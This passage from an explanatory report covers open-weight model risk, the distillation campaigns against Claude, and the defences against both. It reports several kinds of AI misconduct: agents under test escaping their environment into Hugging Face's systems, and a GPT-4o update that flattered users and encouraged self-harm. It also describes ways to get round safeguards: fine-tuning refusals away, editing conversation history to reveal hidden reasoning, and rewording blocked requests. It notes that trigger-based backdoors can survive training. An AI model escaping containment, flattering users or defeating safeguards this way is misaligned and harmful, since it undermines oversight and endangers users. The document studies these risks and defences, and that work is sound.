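Besides monitoring use, a closed model's developer can correct mistakes after release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over three million times a month. Users can also switch off any filter that comes with an open-weight model.

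Users can also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards appeared after its release, and that thousands exist for open-weight models in general. Developers have tried to make safety training harder to undo, and some report that their defences withstand thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that even the best of these defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers test them.

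A student model's refusals therefore protect ordinary users, who run it unmodified, much more than they hinder someone determined to misuse it. To hinder that person, the model would have to lack the dangerous knowledge.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning about biological threats by filtering the training text. They dropped every document that contained at least two terms related to such threats, about 8% of the total. In a less strict version, they ran some of the flagged documents through a small classifier and restored those it labelled harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion parameters, did as well on unrelated tests as models trained on unfiltered text. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on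 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by later safety training could resist.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. Casper and colleagues add that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the harder part for an attacker may be finding suitable text. Filtering seems to work best for whole areas of science and is less promising for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Distillation could also undo filtering, since a filtered student might learn the missing material from an unfiltered teacher's traces.

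Filtering also requires a developer to train two models if it wants to sell the full model to trusted customers and publish a safer one. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a project by the companies AE Studio and Anthropic, proposes training one model with a large core and a small, removable module for each sensitive subject. Text about virology always updates the virology module but updates the core only some of the time, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. Deleting the module then removes most of that knowledge.

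Roland and colleagues tested deleting modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. At sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, this worked about as well as training separate models on filtered data. For five combinations of subjects, it took a fifth of the computing. Deletion worked better than filtering when half of the training text had no subject label, because unlabelled virology text still tended to update the virology module, whereas filtering left that text in the training set.

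Anthropic pointed to this research in July 2026 as a promising way to make open-weight models safer, but the evidence is still limited. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the deleted knowledge with only about half a million tokens, compared with 300 million in O'Brien's test. They haven't tried the method on the largest models or checked whether the separation survives later fine-tuning, including trace distillation.

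### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to estimate how much harm a well-funded attacker could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They reduced the model's refusals to almost zero without reducing its general ability, then trained it further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

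In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed o3 on one of the company's four tests and lower on the others. On outside tests it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than an open-weight version of R1 with web access. In hacking, the extra training made little difference. The model stayed behind o3 and couldn't complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach "High" capability in either area. In biology, "High" means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

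The test also cast doubt on mild filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model that had trained on the full amount. O'Brien and colleagues removed far more of the relevant text, which may be why their filter worked and OpenAI's didn't.

Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival open-weight models the same harmful training, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already do. But they used small training sets and simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. They also warn against judging each release only by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond existing models, because small increases could still add up to a dangerous level of risk. Their results apply to a model from August 2025, and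 open-weight models have become much more capable since.

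## Copying reasoning from closed models, and the defences against it

Terms of service and hidden traces have not stopped people from copying closed models. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of collecting these models' outputs, often through false accounts. Most of the evidence is in the providers' logs, so outsiders have to judge the accusations from what the accusers publish.

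### From DeepSeek's R1 to the February 2026 disclosures

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1. According to Interconnects, OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had manipulated OpenAI's API to get reasoning traces that customers weren't supposed to see. OpenAI said it had some evidence but gave no details.

DeepSeek answered indirectly in its paper on R1, saying that the web pages used to train V3, R1's base model, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them. DeepSeek said it had not intentionally added synthetic text in the final phase of that training. V3's exposure to those answers could explain why the models resemble each other, but it doesn't settle the accusation, which was about hidden traces that ordinary web pages wouldn't contain.

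In February 2026, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, but didn't name who was behind it. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had been getting around its access restrictions.

Anthropic published the most detailed disclosure. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fake accounts, and attributed over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed the extraction requests with other customers' traffic.

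Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, payment methods and request metadata. Other AI companies had seen some of the same users. The metadata on Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

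This is fairly specific evidence that people at the three companies used Claude in ways Anthropic prohibits. It is weaker evidence of what the companies did with the results. Lambert suspected in Interconnects that DeepSeek's share came from a small team that most of the company knew nothing about.

### Did Claude Fable teach Kimi K3?

Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. The administration said that Moonshot had used Fable's outputs in Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that some researchers saw no evidence for this, and that some of them pointed to K3's technical innovations. Lambert pointed out that the timing was also tight,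 since Fable 5 had come out only in June.

Anthropic published more evidence two months later, and it supports only part of the White House's claim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, but in one ten-day period most of Moonshot's requests went to Claude Opus. Anthropic also says only one of its extraction cases involved Fable, and that case seems to be Zhipu's. So Moonshot probably did train on Claude's outputs, but the published evidence doesn't show that it trained K3 on Fable's.

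### Anthropic's September figures

The same publication accuses seven Chinese developers. The table sets its figures beside the earlier ones:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
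| Zhipu | not named | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | not given | not given |
| SenseTime | not named | not given | not given |

DeepSeek's two-week figure is about 80 times its February total. Lambert's view that DeepSeek had collected too little to matter was reasonable in February but would be harder to defend now. Alibaba's campaign, which peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, is by far the largest. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for the earlier campaigns. At that rate, 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, compared with about 20 billion in the fine-tuning set for Ai2's Olmo 3.

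However, many of these exchanges were probably never used as training examples. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up traces it had already collected, and that Alibaba also had Claude help build its training software. It says DeepSeek and Moonshot forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the replies as their own models' work. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but Anthropic doesn't say what fraction. One DeepSeek customer was handling data from a Russian defence agency, and the forwarded requests exposed live passwords for a government database.

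Some developers got Claude's text indirectly. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from services that logged their users' conversations. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's.

The most worrying accusation for safety is that, before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu's researchers built hacking challenges from public lists of software flaws and collected solutions from another American company's model, using Claude Opus 4.6 mainly as a grader. They had tried Fable first but gave up because its cybersecurity safeguards got in the way. Anthropic says it saw Zhipu employees choose the other two models because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. If that's right, effective defences at one company can simply lead distillers to use a competitor's model.

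American intelligence and law-enforcement agencies went further on 8 September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six developers and calls distillation the core of their strategy. The agencies say China's government probably knew about it. They also say DeepSeek trained both V3 and R1 this way, which conflicts with DeepSeek's account. But neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much China's AI industry depends on distillation, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out.

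### What Chinese documents show

In July 2026 Reuters looked for evidence that didn't come from the accusers, reviewing more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, some compiled by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) reports that researchers at military institutions had trained small specialised models on American models' outputs.

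A larger review followed in November, in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). It covered more than 300 papers, patents, job advertisements, and company and government documents. In one of the papers, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In a 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to teach a small model to coordinate several agents.

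These documents are better evidence than an accusation, because the researchers describe their own work. The projects were small compared with the campaigns Anthropic describes, and the researchers published them openly. The Shanghai team warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original research. Government documents encourage companies to use distillation, mainly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but contain no instruction to distil American models.

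At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation to their American counterparts as a standard technique. According to AsiaOne, they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm promises. An American official called large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up so much, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies said it was one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Alibaba, Meituan and the university did not respond to Reuters.

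### How providers protect their reasoning

The most common defence is to hide the reasoning trace or show only a summary. Anthropic and OpenAI both found in tests that models learn less from summaries than from full traces. Google used to show Gemini's reasoning but later hid it, probably because it feared distillation. Hiding the traces also prevents honest customers from reading the full reasoning to find out where an answer went wrong.

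Claude must still have access to its earlier hidden reasoning to continue a long task, so Anthropic passes that reasoning along with the conversation in encrypted form. In August 2026, researchers showed that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning from closed models, and the providers then fixed the vulnerability.

One of Anthropic's newer defences limits changes to the conversation's history. Attackers had often edited the text before the encrypted reasoning to make Claude reveal it. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't make such edits with Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Some developers have had to change their software because it edited the history for harmless reasons, such as shortening a long conversation. 许 adds that older Claude models can't read newer models' reasoning, and that only the organisation that made the original request can use Sonnet 5.5's reasoning.

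Anthropic also runs a two-stage classifier to detect and block attempts to extract reasoning. It wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but if extraction is rare, legitimate requests could still make up a large share of those blocked. For example, if 1,000 of every million requests were extraction attempts, a classifier that caught all of them and wrongly blocked 0.1% of the rest would block 1,000 extraction attempts and 999 legitimate requests.

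Blocked requests used to be free, so an attacker could keep rewording a request at little cost. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for any request blocked by a filter with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. It also sets lower usage limits for accounts that keep sending such requests. An honest customer who sends 10,000 requests might pay for up to ten that the filter blocked by mistake.

Finally, Anthropic closes accounts. It has banned tens of thousands, some within two hours of their first attempt, and it can ask customers it suspects to prove who they are. Because banning accounts one at a time does little, Anthropic tries to trace them to one organisation and close them together. But when it banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly switched to another group.

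These measures also lose Anthropic money, because the distillers were paying customers. Turning them away meant giving up what the company calls meaningful revenue from trillions of tokens. 许 reports Anthropic's complaint that this lost revenue gives providers a reason to do nothing. The company wants other developers and hosting services to adopt similar defences so that distillers can't move to a less protected model.

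### How much a 90 to 99% reduction achieves

Anthropic said in October that early evidence showed its new methods had left distillers extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, a reduction of about 90 to 99% (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

Anthropic can only count the extraction it detects. If distillers have found a method it doesn't recognise, or are buying transcripts from a service that logs its users, the real reduction is smaller. The figure also covers only reasoning. Distillers can still collect Claude's final answers and summaries, or use Claude to write tasks and grade other models.

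Even a real 99% cut could leave a useful amount of data. If it applied equally to all of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, about 1.5 million would remain, nearly twice as many examples as DeepSeek used to train its six R1 students. A few hundred good examples can be enough for a student that already knows the subject, as in Ye and colleagues' experiments. The first traces in a subject probably help a student more than later ones, so its performance would fall proportionally less than the amount of data.

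A cut that large still makes each trace more expensive, leaves the distiller fewer traces to choose from, and slows down anyone who needs fresh ones from each new model. The defence is meant to make the resulting student models worse, but nobody has yet published a test of how much worse they are.

### Outputs that teach badly

Another approach lets distillers take the text but makes it less useful for training their models. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards of this kind that would not harm the service for ordinary customers.

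Giving suspected distillers wrong answers might not work well, because Guha and colleagues' small student models learned about as much from unchecked traces as from checked ones. Damaging the reasoning itself looks more promising, since it lowered their student model's performance far more.

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed a more precise method in *Antidistillation Sampling*. The idea is to find the tokens that would do a student the most harm and have the teacher write them a little more often. Because the provider can't see the distiller's student, it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, with weights *θ*. Let *ℓ*(*θ*) be the stand-in's loss on a set of test problems, so a higher value means worse performance. Training the stand-in on token *v* moves its weights in the direction ∇log *p<sub>θ</sub>*(*v*), and the harm is proportional to

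$$h(v) = \nabla \ell(\theta) \cdot \nabla \log p_\theta(v) \approx \frac{\log p_{\theta + \epsilon \nabla \ell}(v) - \log p_\theta(v)}{\epsilon}$$

Calculating a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. The right-hand side avoids this by comparing two copies of the stand-in, the original and one whose weights have moved a small distance *ε* in the direction that makes it worse. Any token that the worse copy prefers gets a positive score. The teacher then samples from

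$$q_{\text{new}}(v) \propto q(v)\, e^{\lambda h(v)}$$

where *λ* sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher gives "so", "hence" and "thus" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the harm scores are 0, 1 and 0. With *λ* = 0.2, the probability of "hence" rises only to 0.34. With *λ* = 1 it rises to 0.54, and "hence" becomes the teacher's most likely word.

In tests on mathematics problems, students trained on the altered traces did much worse than students trained on ordinary traces from an equally accurate teacher, even when the student came from a different model family than the stand-in. But strengthening the defence makes the teacher less accurate, and generating each token requires two extra runs of the small model. If the provider can't tell distillers from other customers, everyone gets the worse text. The distiller can have another model rewrite the traces before training,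 which might make the defence less effective.

### Marks that survive training

A watermark could help to prove distillation, though it doesn't prevent it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a common design in 2023. At each position, a secret key and the preceding token determine how the vocabulary is split into a "green" half and a "red" half, and the model slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice this preference, but someone with the key can detect it by counting the green tokens.

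In *T* tokens of unmarked text, about half should be green, with a standard deviation of √*T*/2. If a suspected student produces 1,000 tokens and 550 are green, the excess is 3.2 standard deviations. If it produces 10,000 tokens and 5,500 are green, the excess is 10 standard deviations, which is practically impossible by chance. An investigator who can collect enough text will therefore be able to detect a student that has picked up even a weak form of the teacher's bias toward green tokens.

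Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that student models pick up a watermark from their training text. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, they fine-tuned models on watermarked answers and detected the watermark with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, even when only 5% of the training text carried it. Detecting it this reliably requires access to the student's weights, so the method suits open-weight models well.

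Distillers can remove inherited watermarks. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, did so by paraphrasing the training text or by correcting the student's word preferences after training. The second method kept most of what the student had learned. A watermark would be better evidence than a model that introduces itself as Claude, but it can't show how the text reached the student. A company whose model carried one could still say, as DeepSeek did, that other models' answers were already on the web.

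### Contract, copyright and trade secrets

Training on another model's outputs is not in itself illegal. The clearest civil claim is breach of contract. AsiaOne notes that OpenAI's terms restrict the use of outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic's forbid it without permission. But a contract binds only those who agree to it. Anthropic would have to show that a Chinese company was behind accounts opened in other people's names, and then collect damages from it. If SenseTime bought its transcripts from a vendor, it may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms for that text.

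Lambert recalls in Interconnects that American academics and open-model builders worried about these terms in 2022 and 2023, then mostly stopped when no provider took action against small developers.

Copyright offers closed-model developers limited help against distillation. American law protects only works with a human author, and a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a machine can't be an author. A reasoning trace that Claude writes on its own therefore probably has no copyright for Anthropic to enforce. If a person has contributed enough to a text for copyright to protect it, that person is usually the customer. Copyright also protects a text's particular wording but not the methods or skills a model can learn from it, which are what a distiller wants.

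Trade-secret law may suit hidden reasoning better, because providers try to keep it secret. The American statute prohibits obtaining a secret by misrepresentation but allows reverse engineering. A distiller would presumably argue that studying a product's outputs is reverse engineering, and a provider would point to the false names and the tricks used to reveal the reasoning. Neither argument matters much if the accounts ran on stolen credit cards or stolen API keys, as Anthropic alleges, because that is fraud regardless of what the text was for. Sanctions would avoid some of these difficulties because they don't require a company to win a lawsuit.

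Many people have little sympathy for the complaints because the companies making them trained their own models on other people's writing. OpenAI and Anthropic have argued in court that training on copyrighted books without permission can be fair use. If a company may train a model on a novelist's book without a licence, it seems odd that a customer may not train one on Claude's answers, which have no human author and which the customer paid for.

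The companies can reply that reading public text is different from opening thousands of false accounts, and that distillers aim to build a direct competitor. But some authors make similar complaints, saying that AI companies used pirated copies of their books and that chatbots now compete with them. The objection is strong against the idea that a provider owns whatever others learn from its model. It doesn't excuse using stolen cards or forwarding customers' private data, and it doesn't affect whether the resulting models are safe to publish.

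## The arguments for and against publishing the weights

The argument over open weights became a political fight in July 2026, after a Chinese open-weight model came close to the best American closed ones. Moonshot released the model, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, on 16 July. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that K3 scores near the top of industry benchmarks and costs much less than its rivals. Fortune (2026) cites Bank of America analysts who found that K3 was the most expensive Chinese model so far but still cost half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

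Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the US government might ban such models. In 2025 officials had considered putting Chinese developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would cut off American access without a licence, and making companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who opposed regulation blocked both ideas, but some of them had since left. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, senior officials also discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with the developers.

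The officials were worried about Chinese models, and CFR, an American think tank, points out that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open weights as such. But Chinese models and open models were hard to separate in practice, because six of the seven best open models in early July were Chinese, according to Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute.

American technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged the government to avoid premature restrictions. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon. Google and OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic didn't sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

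Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful models than America's and use them for military dominance or repression. That danger is the same whether or not anyone publishes the models, and a government might train the most dangerous ones in secret. He also worries about cyberattacks and biological attacks, for which he considers open weights riskier, wherever they come from. But he argues that banning American businesses from using them wouldn't help, because the attackers are unlikely to be American businesses.

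Amodei asked instead for tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He thinks distillation lets Chinese developers get around a shortage of chips and come within a few months of the American leaders, though not overtake them. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) objected that Anthropic wants to ban everything that makes open models good. That is too strong, since the proposals would not affect a harmless model trained without Claude's help. But Chinese developers who rely on American chips or Claude's outputs would have worse models, as Amodei intends.

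The administration backed off for the time being. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by October the administration had put no developer on the Entity List over distillation.

Both sides had money at stake. A ban would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from cheaper competitors, while Nvidia and the cloud companies earn more when many customers run their own models. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry". These interests are a reason to check each side's claims carefully, but they don't show which claims are wrong.

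### What people gain from open weights

Price is the simplest reason to use an open-weight model. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, says that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). A company that spends $100,000 a month on a leading closed model would cut its bill to $21,600 if it moved 80% of the work to a model that costs a fiftieth as much. Because any company can host a published model, hosts also have to compete. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance made a similar argument about costs in December.

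The low prices may not last. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that leading Chinese developers were making heavy losses, with support from state funds and subsidised computing. Distillation also lets a developer sell an ability without paying to discover it. If cheap student models appear within months, closed developers have less time to recover their research costs and may do less research. There was little sign of this by the summer, when Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported that business customers were still paying Anthropic premium prices.

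Running a model on their own machines protects people's access to it as well as their privacy. In June 2026, American export restrictions forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for nearly three weeks. Customers could have kept using a model they had already downloaded.

However, people can have a model's weights without knowing what behaviour was trained into them. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, points out that a developer could train a model to misbehave only when it meets a rare trigger. Ordinary tests could miss this, and the behaviour could survive further training. Sequoia doesn't accuse any Chinese company of doing so, and it considers the risk acceptable for many consumer products but not for defence or critical infrastructure. Customers of closed models can't rule out hidden behaviour either, although an American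 provider is answerable to American courts.

Researchers need open weights for much of their safety work. Yong and Bach, for example, needed a model's weights to track its internal signs of willingness to comply with a harmful request. The signatories of the July letter argue that broad access also lets more people find a model's flaws and build safeguards, as it has with open-source software. Amodei doubts that this is generally true. People install a fix for a program because they want it, but someone who wants a model's help with an attack will keep using the unsafe version even after others have fixed the flaw.

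The signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. An incident that month supported this argument. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and spent about two and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, the safety filters on closed models blocked its requests. Aspen Digital reports that Hugging Face instead used Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

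Attackers can download GLM-5.2 too, and they may benefit sooner. Aspen Digital describes Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic used a restricted model, Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, 1,587 serious flaws had been confirmed and Anthropic had reported about 530 of them, but only 75 had a fix. Several of the projects' volunteer maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, so while repairs are this slow, a tool that finds flaws faster could help attackers more than defenders. Developers could also give trusted defenders a closed model with fewer filters, but that would have helped Hugging Face only if it had arranged access before the break-in.

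Some supporters of open weights worry mainly about the concentration of power. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, called the leading closed developers a duopoly in AI revenue and accused them of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. The letter's signatories add that if a few closed services supply everyone, each becomes a single point of failure. Even *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 essay about the dangers of open models, calls them one of the few checks on the power of the leading companies.

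But authoritarian governments can use open models as well, and according to the same essay, China and Russia already use them for surveillance. Most people also can't run the largest models. Even at half a byte per parameter, K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which is more than 17 H100 chips can hold. Publishing a model of that size shifts some power from its developer to chip makers and cloud companies, many of which signed the letter. Small distilled models spread power more widely because people can run them at home.

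### An American alternative, and who may distil

American companies already depend on Chinese open models. Sequoia Capital cites figures showing that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model from scratch, but began fine-tuning it on text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Hazy Research (2025), a Stanford group, argued that Americans should use good Chinese models but also needed their own, or the world would rely on China for updates. Chinese authorities have since discussed restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. If they did, existing downloads would keep working, but products built on them would gradually fall behind.

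*6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026) urged companies such as Microsoft and Meta to publish a comparable American model as soon as possible. Lambert hoped this would turn the debate away from Chinese copying and toward the harder question of how to handle very capable open models from anywhere. An American model would reduce dependence on China, but criminals could misuse it as easily as a Chinese one.

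Some people want American developers to build open-weight models by distilling the leading American ones. A start-up is allowed to train a competing model on Kimi's outputs but not on Claude's or GPT's. Sequoia Capital points out that some American advances may therefore reach American start-ups only after a Chinese company has extracted them and published the result.

Sequoia proposes that closed developers sell training rights to verified companies in the United States and allied countries. The rights could cover only older models, exclude sensitive biology and hacking abilities, and come with audits. If closed developers refused, the government could make such access a condition of major federal contracts. *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (Willison, 2026) describes a more radical proposal by the technology writer Ben Thompson. Congress would declare that collecting data to train models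 is fair use, and would ban terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. AI companies could then keep training on other people's writing, but would have to let others train on their models' outputs. *Distillation Under TRUST* (Thakker, 2026) proposes a joint American and Indian distillation programme to compete with Chinese models in developing countries.

The July letter is less specific. Its signatories, including Garry Tan's start-up investor Y Combinator, defend distillation as a widely used technique and want targeted laws against unlawful extraction. The White House takes a similar position. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Trump's technology adviser Michael Kratsios said legitimate distillation plays a vital role in open innovation, and condemned only large-scale, covert distillation.

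Thompson bases his case partly on the view that distillation is nearly impossible to stop, but Anthropic's reported 90 to 99% cut in extracted reasoning suggests that a provider can at least make it much harder. Closed developers would also object to training their own competitors, although Sequoia's plan would pay them to do so.

A bigger difficulty is that limits on who may buy the training rights stop mattering once a buyer publishes its model. If an American start-up distils Claude and releases the weights, Chinese developers can download the resulting model for free. Leaving biology and hacking out of the training data would reduce the danger of misuse, but it wouldn't keep the start-up's gains in programming or mathematics from Chinese competitors. Sequoia's suggestion of selling access only to older models would help more, because those competitors would get abilities that the leaders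 had already surpassed.

The policy researcher Helen Toner told a Senate committee in April 2026 that some measures against distillation could make American companies less competitive or draw resources away from other threats. Toner (2026) preferred measures that are useful against several threats at once, such as sharing intelligence about misuse.

### What can go wrong after release

Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer needs to find any serious problem before release. The letter's signatories accept this, but reply that closed models are vulnerable too. Lambert cites users of the chat service Discord who got into Mythos Preview while Anthropic was restricting it to a small group. He argues that if Anthropic believes a model has a truly dangerous ability, it shouldn't offer that model through an API at all. This is a fair challenge, but closed developers can at least cut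 off an intruder they discover.

Developers can't monitor open models either. The February essay adds that they can't keep out dangerous users, because anyone can download the weights anonymously. The House committees estimate that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. They also describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This shows that criminals use open models, though a skilled hacker might have broken in without one.

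Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, expects that by the time open models become very dangerous, closed models will be so far ahead that governments could use them to find and stop a terrorist group building a biological weapon. The February essay replies that this would require something close to global surveillance of people who use open models. No country could set that up alone, and many people would consider it worse than restricting the models.

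Misuse of small distilled models is particularly hard to detect, because people can run them without a hosting company that might notice it. Supporters of release usually reply that small models know too little to be dangerous, as the weak science scores of R1's smallest distilled model suggest.

This reassurance is less convincing for hacking, because software can make up for some of a model's weaknesses. A harness is a program that gives a model tools, memory and a way to work through long tasks. Aspen Digital reports that Aisle, a security company, claims to have matched or beaten some of Mythos' discoveries by combining openly available models with harnesses. Aisle has a commercial interest in this claim, and finding flaws in chosen programs is only part of an attack. Still, testing a model without a harness could underestimate what it can do with one. The same techniques also help defenders.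 Cisco, for example, has released small open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities.

Amodei worries more about biology than about hacking. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. A software company can send out a fix over the internet, but a government has to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. The letter's argument that defenders need equal access is therefore much weaker for biology than for computer security.

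It is less clear how much a model would help such an attacker. The February essay cites a test of knowledge relevant to weapons on which OpenAI's o1 scored about 87%, compared with 60% for human experts. It also cites a more practical test, in which leading models outperformed virologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Neither test measures whether a novice could carry out the whole process, including growing a virus in a laboratory. A developer can also try to keep the dangerous knowledge out of an open model, as O'Brien and colleagues did by filtering the training text.

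Finally, an open release lets rivals, such as a foreign company or army, fine-tune the model or use it as a teacher without paying for the original training. This argument applies mainly to American releases, but at present most of the benefit goes to American companies, such as Cognition, that build on Chinese models like Kimi. An American open model well ahead of K3 could help Chinese developers a great deal, but one no better than K3 would give them little they don't already have.

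### The marginal-risk test

The same comparison works for other dangers. In 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a procedure for estimating a release's marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people can already do. Applied to a single model, the steps are roughly as follows:

1. Describe a specific threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have.
2. Find out what that attacker can already do with search engines, existing software and published models.
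3. Check which defences already exist, such as spam filters or controls on laboratory supplies.
4. Measure how much the new model adds. Remove its refusals first, since an attacker would, then compare results on the same tasks with and without it.
5. Estimate how quickly and cheaply defenders could respond to the added danger.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

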